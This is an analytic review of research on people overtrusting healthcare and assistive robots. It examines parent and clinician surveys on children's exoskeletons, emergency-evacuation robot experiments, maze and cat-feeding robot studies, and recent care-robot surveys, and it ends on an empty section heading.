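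Pilots and radiologists have professional training, but a family using a healthcare robot at home may have had only an afternoon with a therapist. Borenstein and colleagues point out that people may get access to a robot before they have had enough training or clearly understand what it can do. Untrained people also overtrust ordinary automation. The 2017 chapter mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into lakes and off cliffs. Training only partly solves the problem. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the advice was wrong, and Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Families may need practice with the device's failures as well as its ordinary use, since they could come to trust it too much after weeks of smooth walking.

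The strongest contrast with reliance is that people do new things because of the device. A physician has to diagnose her patient with or without the program, but a girl who can't climb stairs alone is in no danger from them until somebody puts her in an exoskeleton. Other automation can also have this effect. Automatic landing systems, for example, let pilots land in fog that would otherwise send them to another airport. Some healthcare robots don't have it, such as a fall monitor, which doesn't let a child attempt anything new.

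When a device does make new activities possible, a study has to record what the person would have done without it. A climb has no correct answer to check it against, as a physician's diagnosis does, so researchers would need to know whether the father would have carried his daughter without the device.

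## What parents and clinicians say in surveys

In January 2017, Borenstein and colleagues surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities. More than 62% said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle a risky situation in an exoskeleton. The researchers take this as a sign that parents may overtrust the device. But they asked about trust in the child and did not ask what the parents would allow without the exoskeleton.

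### The parent survey

The researchers recruited parents through Facebook pages about assistive technology, special-education technology and support for parents of children with special needs. The online survey took about ten minutes and had 25 questions plus an attention check. It ran on 18 and 19 January, and 97 of the 108 people who opened it met the conditions for inclusion. Their children were just under nine years old on average and ranged from one to 22.

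The trust question began, "How much trust would you have in your child to handle a risky situation", with climbing stairs as an example and the child wearing a robotic exoskeleton. About 4% of parents were very concerned and 12% were somewhat concerned. Another 22% had some concern but would also trust their child. The remaining 62% would trust their child either typically (53%) or completely (9%).

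The researchers also asked parents which activities they thought their child would try in an exoskeleton, and let them tick more than one. Walking got 83 ticks, running 59, climbing 27 and jumping 16. Borenstein and colleagues describe the last three as activities that exoskeletons were not designed for or that would put a child at significant risk. Those three account for 102 of the 185 ticks, or 55%, but a parent who ticked all three is counted three times, so the number of parents who ticked at least one could be anywhere from 59 to 97.

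The researchers conclude from these answers that parents "appear to accept a level of risk that is not warranted" by the abilities of the child or the machine. They add, more cautiously, that overtrust "may be occurring".

### From trust in the child to overtrust of the robot

A father could answer that he completely trusts his daughter because he knows she is sensible and expects her to stop at the bottom of the stairs and call him. He would be among the 62%, but he doesn't overestimate the exoskeleton and might think it useless on stairs. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their question is more directly about the child than the technology, but argue that it still suggests how parents view the two together.

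A later analysis of the same answers gives some reason to doubt this. Parents apparently reported more trust if they considered their child less adventurous, although the correlation was weak (0.28). They would answer this way if they took the question literally and thought about their child's judgement.

Borenstein and colleagues also never asked how far parents would trust the child in a risky situation without the exoskeleton. Their survey therefore can't test their suggestion that parents may accept greater risks when they consider the child and machine together than when they consider the child alone. Morrongiello and Major asked mothers what they would allow both with and without safety gear, so they could see whether the gear made a difference. Borenstein and colleagues also didn't ask how severe the child's disability was. They accepted any disability affecting movement, muscle control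 or balance, and some of these children may have climbed stairs every day without help.

The question about activities has a different weakness, because it concerns what a child would try, not what a parent would allow. A mother who expects her son to try jumping may keep hold of him for that reason. The researchers did ask where parents would want their child to be able to use an exoskeleton. School was the most common answer (77 parents), followed by outdoors (57), at home (48) and in a hospital or other healthcare setting (45). But the question began "In the future", so the answers are weak evidence about current devices.

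Borenstein and colleagues then combine the two results, writing that most of the parents would trust their child even though they know the child may attempt risky activities. They don't report how many parents gave both answers, which they would need to do to show this. The percentages imply that about 60 parents gave one of the two most trusting answers and 37 didn't. All 27 parents who expected climbing could be among those 37, so the published totals don't establish that any parent both expected climbing and typically trusted the child. For running, at least 22 of the 97 parents must have given both answers, because 59 expected it and at most 37 of those could be outside the trusting group. The true overlap is probably larger, but the published totals don't show that it includes most parents.

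The parents' comments are also evidence against simple overtrust. Most parents briefly mentioned safety worries, usually that the child would fall or get hurt. One worried that the exoskeleton itself would injure her daughter in a fall. Another doubted that a son with a cognitive delay could judge what was safe. These parents had at least thought about the risk, though people can worry about a danger and still underestimate it.

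Some of the 62% may well have overtrusted exoskeletons, which at the time could give only limited help with slow walking in controlled conditions, but their answers couldn't show which part of the two-part definition applied to them. One parent might have thought the device could climb stairs, while another might have known it couldn't but expected it to soften a fall. Borenstein and colleagues join the two parts with "or" and offer both as possible readings of the same answers.

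### Who answered the parent survey

The researchers expected recruiting enough parents to take weeks and were surprised to finish in two days. Kabacińska and colleagues, by contrast, kept their survey about social robots open for a year, advertised it with posters and pamphlets at a children's hospital, and received responses from 56 parents. Facebook reaches far more people than a waiting room does, which could by itself explain the faster recruitment.

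The make-up of the sample is more puzzling. Of the 97 parents, 72 were men, whereas 87% of participants in the hospital survey were female. About two-thirds of the parents had a master's or other advanced degree, and 75% said their child had already used a robotic exoskeleton, although Borenstein and colleagues note that access to these robots is expensive. When the group later surveyed clinicians who treat children with movement disabilities, only about a quarter said they worked with children who used a robotic exoskeleton.

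The parents may have answered honestly. The researchers deliberately looked for parents with experience of assistive technology. They also defined an exoskeleton as a wearable machine "covering the arms or legs", so a parent whose child had used a powered arm support could correctly answer yes. Some parents may have counted an ordinary brace, despite a link to a picture of a powered exoskeleton. But some respondents may have invented their answers, which an attention check wouldn't detect because it only catches carelessness. Some may also have taken part more than once. The survey was anonymous, and the researchers admit that they couldn't fully prevent repeat entries.

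The 75% matters because parents who reported experience with an exoskeleton gave much more trusting answers. On a scale from 1 (very concerned) to 5 (completely trusting), they averaged 3.77, compared with 2.85 for the other parents. The 62% would probably have been lower in a sample with fewer experienced parents. That figure can't serve as an estimate for parents of disabled children in general, because most of them have presumably never seen their child in an exoskeleton.

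### The clinician survey

The same three researchers and a fourth author surveyed clinicians between 11 October and 14 December 2017. They recruited them through a children's hospital system in Atlanta, a professional academy for cerebral palsy and developmental medicine, and Facebook groups, and gave each a $20 gift card. Of the 98 people who opened the survey, 20 skipped or failed the attention check, leaving 58 women and 20 men.

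The researchers asked how much these clinicians trusted "a child wearing a robotic exoskeleton to use the device safely" outside the clinic. About 57% were concerned, including 14% who were very concerned. Another 35% had some concern but also trusted the child, and 7.5% gave one of the two most trusting answers. The question didn't specify whether an adult would be present, which could change a clinician's answer.

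Clinicians were also more likely than parents to expect a child in an exoskeleton to try climbing (about 62% compared with 28%) or jumping (about 46% compared with 16%). If the clinicians are right about these parents' children, many parents underestimate how often their child will be in danger. Those parents would be misjudging the risk because they misjudged their child's behaviour, not necessarily the robot. But the clinicians had to imagine a typical child, and several objected that the answer depended on age, temperament and stage of development. Nobody observed children to check either group's predictions.

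The researchers asked about trust in the device itself only in the clinician survey, where they had clinicians guess what other people thought. About 64% of clinicians predicted that parents would trust an exoskeleton, strongly or to some degree, to keep their child safe. Only 41% predicted the same of healthcare providers. The 64% figure is close to the parents' own 62% but doesn't confirm it, because the clinicians were predicting trust in a machine, while the parents were reporting trust in a child.

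### Comparing the two groups

Clinicians averaged 2.4 on the five-point scale, and parents averaged 3.5. The difference is too large to be explained by sampling chance, but its meaning is uncertain because the groups answered different questions. Parents were asked how their own child would handle a risky situation, while clinicians were asked whether children in general would use a device safely outside the clinic. When comparing the averages, the researchers describe both as trust in a child using an exoskeleton safely outside a clinical setting, but they did not ask parents about that.

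Parents and therapists could both be right even though their answers differ, because they may be judging different children. A mother may know that her cautious twelve-year-old can be trusted, while a therapist may know that many other children can't.

Experience with exoskeletons may explain part of the gap. Of the 96 parents who answered the trust question, 72 reported such experience, compared with 20 of the 78 clinicians. If the same share of parents as clinicians had experience, and the averages for parents with and without it stayed the same, the parents' overall average would be about 3.1, closing roughly 40% of the gap. Experience made little difference among clinicians, who averaged 2.5 with it and 2.33 without.

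Among people with no experience, the researchers found no significant difference between parents (2.85) and clinicians (2.33), and they suggest that the two groups tend to report similar levels of trust. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 24 parents whose answers varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, puts the parents' average between about zero and one point above the clinicians'. The two groups could therefore have the same level of trust, or differ almost as much as parents and clinicians do overall.

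The researchers asked each parent only once, so the survey can't show whether using an exoskeleton makes parents trust too much. It is equally possible that trusting parents are more willing to let a child try one. Experience may also have given parents good reasons for confidence, such as seeing their child learn to walk in the device or learning that a therapist always stands within reach. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same parents before and after their child starts using an exoskeleton, and compare their answers with how well the child does with the device.

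The clinician paper also seems to contain a reversed comparison. In its text, parents are more comfortable than clinicians with computers and phones, but less comfortable with new technology such as robots. The percentages point the other way in both cases:

| | Parents | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very comfortable with computing technology | 27% | 88% |
| Somewhat comfortable with computing technology | 65% | 10% |
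| Very comfortable with new advanced technology | 52% | 30% |
| Somewhat comfortable with new advanced technology | 31% | 49% |

The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded "very comfortable" as 1 and then read a higher score as greater comfort. A rough recalculation from the full percentages gives differences with about the same statistical significance as reported, but in the opposite direction. The mistake doesn't affect the trust scores, for which the averages and percentages agree, but it casts doubt on the finding that parents who were more comfortable with new technology trusted their child more in an exoskeleton. If the researchers used the same coding for that correlation, the less comfortable parents were the more trusting ones.

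### Warnings, and devices that stop

Both surveys included questions about what should happen if a child wearing an exoskeleton got into a risky situation. Among parents, 48% wanted a warning to go to them first and 41% wanted it to go to the child. Clinicians preferred warning the parent by a wider margin, 72% to 17%. The two groups also differed over what the device should do for the child.

| Best way to notify or protect the child | Parents | Clinicians |
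|---|---|---|
| Sound | 32% | 29% |
| Visual warning | 34% | 0% |
| Vibration | 14% | 9% |
| Slow down | 6% | 5% |
| Stop working | 14% | 36% |
| Several signals, or signals suited to the child | – | 17% |

Forty-six percent of parents preferred to receive their own warnings by phone call or text message. A text could help if a child was wandering towards the stairs, but if she had already lost her balance, she would reach the floor before anyone read it.

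Stopping the device may be the safest choice on level ground, where both feet are on the floor for part of each walking step. The device can wait for that moment and leave the child standing. Stopping is riskier on stairs, where she has to put one foot on the next step with the knee bent, shift her weight onto it and straighten the leg to lift her body. If the motors lose power during this movement, her knee may fold. If the joints lock instead, her body keeps moving but she can't take the quick extra step that people use to catch themselves when they stumble. In either case, she is also carrying the machine's weight and could fall down the stairs.

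Borenstein and colleagues noted that 14% of parents wanted the exoskeleton to stop working in a risky situation, that about 28% expected their child to climb in it, and that stopping in response to a climb could cause serious harm. Yet clinicians, the more worried group, chose stopping more than twice as often as parents. The preceding question on warnings had given clinicians unsupervised stair climbing as its example of a risky situation, so they may have pictured the exoskeleton stopping before the stairs rather than halfway up. "Stop working" covers both, and a future survey should offer them as separate answers.

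Parents also had to answer these questions as if the exoskeleton could recognise a risky situation. They could choose between five kinds of response, but they couldn't say that the device might miss the danger. Borenstein and colleagues still take the answers as a sign that parents trust the technology to warn their child. In the clinician paper they go further, writing that a significant portion of parents would supervise their children remotely through text alerts. But the parents had said only how they would like to receive a warning, and a parent who wants a text message may also intend to be in the room.

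### Surveys and interviews from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since asked many more people about robots in care, but mostly to find out whether they would accept the robots. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* uses the Almere model, a questionnaire-based model of why people accept assistive robots, which includes trust as one of the factors. Questionnaires of this kind can show that one person trusts a robot more than another does, but not that either trusts it too much. To determine that, researchers would have to compare the scores with what the robot can do.

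Few studies have measured how much hospital and nursing staff trust robots. In *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for studies published from 2015 to 2025 in which medical staff interacted with a robot and reported their trust in it. They found three studies, with 17, 20 and 30 participants, and each used a different questionnaire. In the study of 20, at an Estonian nursing clinic, 55% of staff rated the robot trustworthy beforehand. After two weeks 60% did, but only five people answered the second time, so the 60% was three people. Müller and colleagues still report this as a rise in trust.

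In another of the three studies, staff at a French nursing home trusted a robot more when the researchers introduced it as a someone rather than a something, and when its face was more expressive. Müller and colleagues list both among the ways to foster trust. But neither makes the robot better at its job, so if the staff's trust was already about right, these changes would have pushed it too high.

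Even a scale called "perceived safety" may not measure beliefs about danger. In the version that Kabacińska and colleagues used, parents and children rated themselves between pairs of words such as "anxious" and "relaxed", so it measured how calm the robot made them feel. A parent who felt relaxed because she had never thought about the robot's faults would score well.

Interviews can reveal more about what people expect to go wrong. In *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (Tan, Chan and Taye, 2026), 16 nurses in a Singapore hospital discussed robots that their wards had tried but did not routinely use. One worried that nurses "might over rely on it". Others insisted that staff must check the robot and know how to override it. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) were more concerned about privacy, patients' consent and losing their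 jobs, and many wanted robots to support carers without replacing them. None of this is evidence of overtrust. The nurses' caution might suggest the opposite, but they were describing how they ought to treat a robot before they had worked with one every day, and even those who sincerely intend to check it may do so less after six months without a fault.

The recent exoskeleton studies mostly record hopes. In *Understanding the perspectives of older adults and physiotherapists on home-based lower-limb exoskeletons* (Claeys, Embrechts and colleagues, 2025), four older adults wanted a device that would help with stairs, prevent falls and get them up after one. They were describing a device they wanted built, so they could not have been wrong about what it does. In *Acceptability of Overground Wearable Powered Exoskeletons for People with Spinal Cord Injury*, half of the 14 people interviewed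 had hoped to walk again after using an exoskeleton in rehabilitation. Such a hope could encourage patients to overexert themselves, but people can hope for a recovery they know is unlikely.

*Patient and clinician perceptions, expectations, and usability of ankle exoskeletons* (Gomez-Vargas, Uchenna and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which included 27 patients with foot drop, who have trouble lifting the front of the foot. Of these patients, 81% reported no understanding of how exoskeletons work, and the same percentage were very or extremely willing to use one. Their willingness doesn't show overtrust, because they were asked about an exoskeleton that could improve their mobility and didn't have to assume that it would.

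The patients then watched short videos that emphasised what exoskeletons can do and how they might help. Afterwards 96% said they clearly understood how the devices worked, and patients chose stair climbing as the second most useful application, after walking. Gomez-Vargas and colleagues consider this a success for patient education. But they didn't test the patients' knowledge, and the videos may have left some patients more confident than their understanding justified. Asking patients what the devices in the videos could not do would have been a better test.

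Surveys about surgical robots come closer to meeting the capability clause because they have found definite false beliefs. The systematic review *From expectations to experiences* reports that in some studies, between 10% and 30% of participants believed the robot operated entirely by itself, when in fact a surgeon controls it. But someone who believes this may refuse the operation, so the false belief doesn't necessarily lead them to accept a risk. In *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, a survey in the United Arab Emirates, only a minority understood how the surgeon controls the robot, and only about a third thought robotic surgery was safe or preferred it to conventional surgery. Many of these people may have trusted the robot too little because they misunderstood it.

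Believing that a robot is safe likewise doesn't satisfy the mitigation clause. In *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery*, about a third of participants considered the robot safer than a human surgeon and 61% were neutral, but no one had to accept additional risk because of that belief. Respondents to a survey by Pagani and others, described in *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees*, did have to choose whether to accept such a risk. Nearly half preferred a surgeon who performed few operations but used a robot to one who performed many without a robot, presumably because they expected the robot to make up for the surgeon's lack of experience. They overtrust the robot only if it doesn't make up for enough, and finding that out requires evidence about surgical results, which a survey of opinions can't provide.

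*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) interprets its results as a tendency towards overtrust in a healthcare robot, the most explicit claim of this kind among the recent studies. Participants had to decide what to do when a family's healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. They were more likely to follow the robot, and most often explained the disagreement by assuming the person had forgotten or overlooked something. This happened whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency.

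To support that interpretation, we would also need to know how often the robot is right. Suppose a robot's record of whether someone has taken a tablet is correct 95% of the time, and the person's memory is correct 80% of the time. Following the robot would usually be sensible, even though it would sometimes lead to a missed or double dose. If the robot were right only 60% of the time, the same choice would be a mistake. The participants' preference is good evidence that people will rely on a robot over a person, but it doesn't show that they trust the robot too much.

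### Questions that would separate the clauses

A better parent survey would concern one particular exoskeleton, whose functions the manufacturer had tested and listed. Researchers could then compare each answer with the facts. For a child who might climb stairs, they could ask:

1. Would you let your child climb a flight of stairs without the exoskeleton while you were in another room?
2. Would you let your child do it in the exoskeleton?
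3. If your child's foot landed half off a step, what would the exoskeleton do? ("I don't know" should be one of the answers.)
4. Out of 100 climbs in the exoskeleton, how many do you think would end in a fall, and what injury would be most likely?
5. If you learned that the exoskeleton could not correct a misplaced foot, would you still allow the climb?
6. Would you still allow it if one climb in 100 ended in a fall? What about five, ten or twenty?

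The first two questions provide the comparison that was missing in 2017. A parent who would allow the climb both with and without the exoskeleton is not taking a new risk because of it, whatever they believe about it. The parents of interest are those who would allow the climb only with the exoskeleton.

Suppose such a father answers that the exoskeleton would correct a misplaced foot. It has no such function, and he would forbid the climb if he knew that, so he satisfies the capability clause. A mother might know that the device can't correct her son's footing but overestimate how well it steadies him. If she expects one fall in 100 climbs and would accept up to five, but the true number is ten, she satisfies the mitigation clause by her own standard. A third parent would accept twenty falls in 100 climbs. That parent may be reckless or may think the climb is worth the risk, but a mistake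 about the robot isn't the reason they allow it.

A parent can make both mistakes, since someone who imagines a safety feature will usually expect fewer falls as well. Question 5 helps separate the two. If learning that the feature doesn't exist is enough to change the parent's mind, the original answer depended on the false belief about the function. Questions 5 and 6 have to come last because parents learn about the device from them, which would influence any later answers.

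As in Morrongiello and Major's study, parents who answer both of the first two questions may feel that they are supposed to give different answers. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning each parent one of the questions, but they would then learn only how the two groups differed, not which parents had changed their minds. Asking the same parents both questions a week or two apart would be a reasonable compromise. A therapist who knows the child could answer the same questions, so that any disagreement with the parents would at least be about the same child, device and staircase.

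The true rate of falls is the hardest number to obtain. Parents' answers would still be worth collecting without it, because question 4 records the risk each parent expects and question 6 records the most risk they would accept. Once someone had measured how often children fall on stairs in that exoskeleton, the researchers could use the answers to work out which parents had overtrusted it.

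## What people do with robots in experiments

Experiments can record what people do when a robot is in front of them, whereas a parent who tells a researcher that she would let her son climb in an exoskeleton risks nothing by saying so. The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots used a fire alarm and did not involve patients. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a meeting room and then filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot when they came out, although half had seen it guide people badly minutes earlier.

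### Following a robot during a fire alarm

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers, mostly college students, followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. They didn't know the purpose of the study or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. With some volunteers, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

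The volunteers then shut the door, filled in a survey and read an article while the smoke set off the alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was lit in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through had exit signs and was in a different direction.

The researchers also tried other kinds of failure on a few more people outside the main experiment. Wagner and colleagues report that, over the whole study, 27 of 29 people followed the robot or stood by it after it had failed, and all 13 people followed it when it had not. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 16 people in the extra studies, of whom 14 followed or stood by. Robinette told R&D World that three of the 42 volunteers left through the marked exit, which would mean 13 of the 16 followed or stood by. This one-person difference matters less than the fact that the total includes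 people who stood by the robot. Someone who waits beside a robot in a smoky corridor hasn't accepted its directions and may be waiting for the experimenter.

Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to mislead people. Several mentioned its illuminated sign. When asked about trust, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this from having just followed it.

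In the main experiment, the robot's earlier mistakes probably didn't have a large effect on whether people followed it, but a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it get lost, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about 5% of the time.

It is also doubtful that the people in the main experiment overtrusted the robot under the capability clause. They believed that it could show them a way out. That belief may have been unfounded, given how the robot had behaved, but it was true, because there was a real exit at the back of the building. A better test was a variant in which the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people did not leave by the way they had come in, and Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that some went towards the room even though furniture was in the way. Anyone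 who believed the fire was real and went towards the room because they thought the robot had found an exit satisfies the capability clause. This variant provides the clearest evidence of overtrust, but it belonged to the smallest part of the study, in which several variants shared 16 people.

A later experiment confirms that people readily follow robots in an emergency. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people and report that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage matches 101 out of 106, so the researchers probably excluded six people from the calculation. A longer route could delay people in a real fire, but a robot that leads them to an exit is doing what they expect of it.

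In the talk abstract *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) nevertheless concludes that people "tend to overtrust robots, relying on them when they should not". A high rate of following a robot doesn't show that people relied on it when they should not have, unless the robot was also wrong. In 2018, Wagner and his co-authors had been less sure that the people in the smoke were trusting the robot at all.

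### Choosing a guide in a maze

The same group had found that people were much less forgiving of a robot on a computer screen. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers had to escape from two mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. One kind of bad robot wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit, and another went to the wrong corner and stopped. Participants didn't know that each robot would perform the same way in the second maze as in the first.

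In the bonus version, the researchers told participants they could earn an extra dollar by getting out within 30 seconds. After that, the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. In the emergency version, participants had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". The researchers recruited people until 30 had followed each kind of robot through the first maze. The table combines the results for the two bad robots because the type of failure made no significant difference.

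| | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 90 of 106 | 90 of 129 |
| Chose it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Chose it again after bad guidance | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Chose it again after bad guidance, but did not say they trusted it | 20 | 10 |

One failure roughly halved the number of people who followed the robot in the emergency version and cut it by 30% in the bonus version. But 17% of people in the bonus version gave up the good robot too, mostly because they wanted to try the maze themselves. The difference between the good and bad robots was only 13 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

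The emergency may not be the only reason for the larger effect in the second experiment. That experiment also used a different robot, with signs and waving arms, and about 30% of its participants refused the robot before the first maze, compared with 15% in the bonus version. Many of those who refused said they didn't want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

Thirty people across the two versions followed a bad robot a second time without saying that they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues later explained that such people considered the robot better than no guidance, but most of the participants gave a different reason in their comments. In the bonus version, 12 of the 20 were curious and only two thought the robot did better than they would alone. In the emergency version, eight of the ten were curious and two thought the robot was better than nothing. The belief that the robot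 was better than nothing was more common among people who said they trusted it.

The 30 also include people who said that trust was not involved in their decision, an answer that Robinette and colleagues group with distrust. The researchers asked the question after the second maze, when the robot had already failed again, so some people may have trusted the robot when they chose it and changed their minds afterwards.

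In the bonus version, following the robot out of curiosity cost participants little. The instructions told them that people with a good robot typically earned about $1.00, people with a bad one about nothing, and people without a robot about $0.50. Participants could therefore expect to earn more by following the robot only if they thought it more likely than not to guide them well. Someone who gave it one chance in three would expect 33 cents instead of 50, so satisfying their curiosity would cost 17 cents. A parent is unlikely to let a child climb stairs in an exoskeleton out of curiosity, so participants who followed the robot for that reason reveal little about overtrust in care.

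Other participants had a false belief about the robot. Six people in each version followed a bad robot because they expected it to do better the second time, although the researchers had programmed it to fail again. Another eight hadn't realised the robot had performed badly. If losing a bonus or a simulated life counts as a risk, these people satisfy the capability clause. They were roughly 20 of the 120 people who had followed a bad robot, far fewer than the 73 who chose it again.

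### Why people followed the robot in the corridor

Wagner and colleagues expected the corridor to produce the same result as the maze, and consider several reasons why it didn't. One is that getting lost on the way to a meeting may not seem relevant to knowing where the fire exits are. Another of their simulations counts against this explanation. A robot led participants through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a needlessly long route, and then an emergency occurred. People who had taken the long route were much less likely to accept the robot's guidance to an exit, so they evidently thought its earlier performance was relevant.

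In that simulation, however, the robot asked people whether they wanted its guidance, whereas in the corridor it only pointed. Many participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the exit sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot. If they didn't realise they had a choice, they didn't meet the conditions for trust in Wagner and colleagues' model. Yet they had walked in through another door a few minutes before, so they knew of a second way out even if they didn't think of it under stress.

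The study had no group without a robot, so we don't know how many people would have used that door anyway. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in real evacuations sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, so the robot may have overcome a strong habit. A simple way to test the importance of choice would be to repeat the experiment with two groups. The robot would point for one group, as before, and ask the other, "Shall I guide you, or will you go back the way you came?"

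A robot in the same room may also be harder to refuse than one on a screen. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot beside them told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction by video. If physical presence has this effect, online studies will underestimate how often patients obey a robot at the bedside.

Another possibility is that the participants felt safe. Some dismissed the smoke as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but didn't feel in immediate danger. The true risk in the corridor was close to zero, because no ethics committee would have let the researchers start a fire, so a participant who thought "they wouldn't let me get hurt" had estimated it correctly. This is a serious problem for any claim about overtrust, because under the rule reconstructed from the risk model, people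 overtrust a robot only if they underestimate the true risk.

Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed the robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because almost everyone followed the robot, which left little room for the two groups to differ.

Participants may also have been obeying the experimenters. They had agreed to take part in a study, and its staff had given them a robot to follow, so continuing to follow it could seem like doing as they were told. Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests instead that the robot itself became an "authority figure" under time pressure. The two explanations are hard to separate in this experiment and would be just as hard to separate in a clinic. A father may believe in an exoskeleton because it looks advanced, or because a therapist he respects gave it to him. He could allow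 too much in either case, but only in the second could the therapist reduce his confidence just by sounding less certain.

In the dormitory study by Booth and colleagues, the students who met the robot at the door didn't know they were in an experiment, so they can't have been trying to please an experimenter or relying on a laboratory's safety rules. According to Wagner and colleagues' summary, groups let the robot in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it was posing as a food delivery robot. But people also hold doors open out of ordinary politeness, even for strangers about whom they have no particular belief.

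### Checking a robot less often

People who live with a healthcare robot must repeatedly decide how far to rely on it. For example, a mother whose son has a bedside monitor can check on him each night or stay in bed. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) simulated a similar series of decisions, but with a cat-feeding robot rather than a healthcare robot.

The 110 participants, 44 in a laboratory and 66 online, imagined a 28-day holiday during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between going on safari, which meant watching a video with interesting facts about the jungle, and travelling to a village where they could check on the cat, which meant watching a video of a boring car journey. If the robot had failed, they could ask relatives to feed the cat, which could survive two and a half days without food.

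The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and if the owner had gone on safari on those days, the cat died.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks per person | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Checks became less frequent as the successes accumulated, and 58% of the cats died. Participants who had a pet in real life lost 51% of their cats and the others lost 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

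Owners could have avoided all risk by checking every second day, since they would never have missed more than two feedings and would have called the relatives in time. That required 14 checks over the four weeks, but participants averaged fewer than 11. Even in the first week, when the robot had little track record, they checked slightly less often than that on average.

It is less clear whether these owners accepted too much risk. After three perfect weeks, a participant might have guessed that the robot would fail on one day in 20. If each day's result were independent of the last, the chance of it failing on three particular days in a row would be about 1 in 8,000, and a sensible person might accept that risk for a better holiday. But mechanical faults usually persist. A feeder that jams on Monday will probably still be jammed on Tuesday, so three failures in a row are much more likely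 than the calculation suggests. Parents could make the same mistake with a fall monitor that rarely misses a fall if they forgot that a loose cable would make it miss every fall until somebody noticed.

Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge the objection that anyone would trust a machine that had worked so many times. They answer that machines do occasionally fail after long periods of success, and that they wanted to simulate this. Their working definition also makes overtrust easy to find, because it covers anyone who uses a system beyond its capabilities and treats the decision to use it as a stand-in for trust. It would therefore include an owner who had correctly judged the risk and accepted it.

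People may have checked less over time because they trusted the robot more, or because they were tired of the car video. Their rising trust ratings favour the first explanation but don't rule out the second. Everyone's robot followed the same schedule, so there was no comparison group whose robot failed early. A group whose robot occasionally failed harmlessly in the first three weeks would help to separate the two explanations, because its members would be equally bored but have less reason to trust the robot.

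Of these experiments, the feeding study is the most relevant to the mitigation clause. The feeder protected the cat most of the time, and participants left the cat unchecked for longer because of it. By contrast, the people in the corridor had to leave the building with or without a robot. In the feeding study, the risk also fell on the cat rather than on the person deciding, as when parents decide for a child. However, the cat was imaginary and participants rated the robot as only moderately realistic, although they said they had behaved much as they would in reality.

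### Robots that give care

In an experiment by Salem and others, people carried out an odd request from a robot even after it had made errors. Wagner and colleagues cite this as evidence that people will ignore both their experience of a robot and their common sense. As in the corridor, though, a participant who complies may be cooperating with the study. The same problem would arise if a faulty care robot asked a patient for personal information. A patient who answered might wrongly believe that the robot would keep the information private, and that belief would satisfy the capability clause if disclosing the information was risky. But the patient might instead assume that the researchers would protect it, as they would in a properly run study. Researchers couldn't tell from the answers alone which of these the patient believed.

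In Xu's comparison of a robot therapist with a human one, participants trusted both equally, which doesn't show whether they trusted either too much.

Suppose patients expect a human therapist and a robot therapist each to notice nine out of ten badly performed movements. If the human notices nine and the robot six, the patients overtrust the robot. They would give the same trust ratings if both therapists noticed nine, which would make their trust accurate, or if only the human fell short, which would mean they overtrust the human. Equal trust is worrying only if the robot is worse at something the patients depend on it for, and a study has to measure that separately from trust.

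Researchers could measure overtrust without endangering anyone. A robot therapist could praise a few movements that the patient performed incorrectly, in exercises where the error is harmless, such as raising an arm to the wrong height. Beforehand, the researchers would tell patients the correct height and ask how many of the robot's comments they expected to be wrong. Patients who expected no mistakes would overtrust the robot in Lee and See's sense. Those who also changed a correct movement to suit the robot would show automation bias. Neither result would meet the two-part definition, because nobody would have accepted a risk.

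*HRI 2020 Keynote Ayanna Howard* (Howard, 2020) mentions studies of overtrust that include healthcare scenarios and children with disabilities. The healthcare paper in the talk's references is the survey of parents, in which no one used a robot.

### Testing warnings and demonstrations

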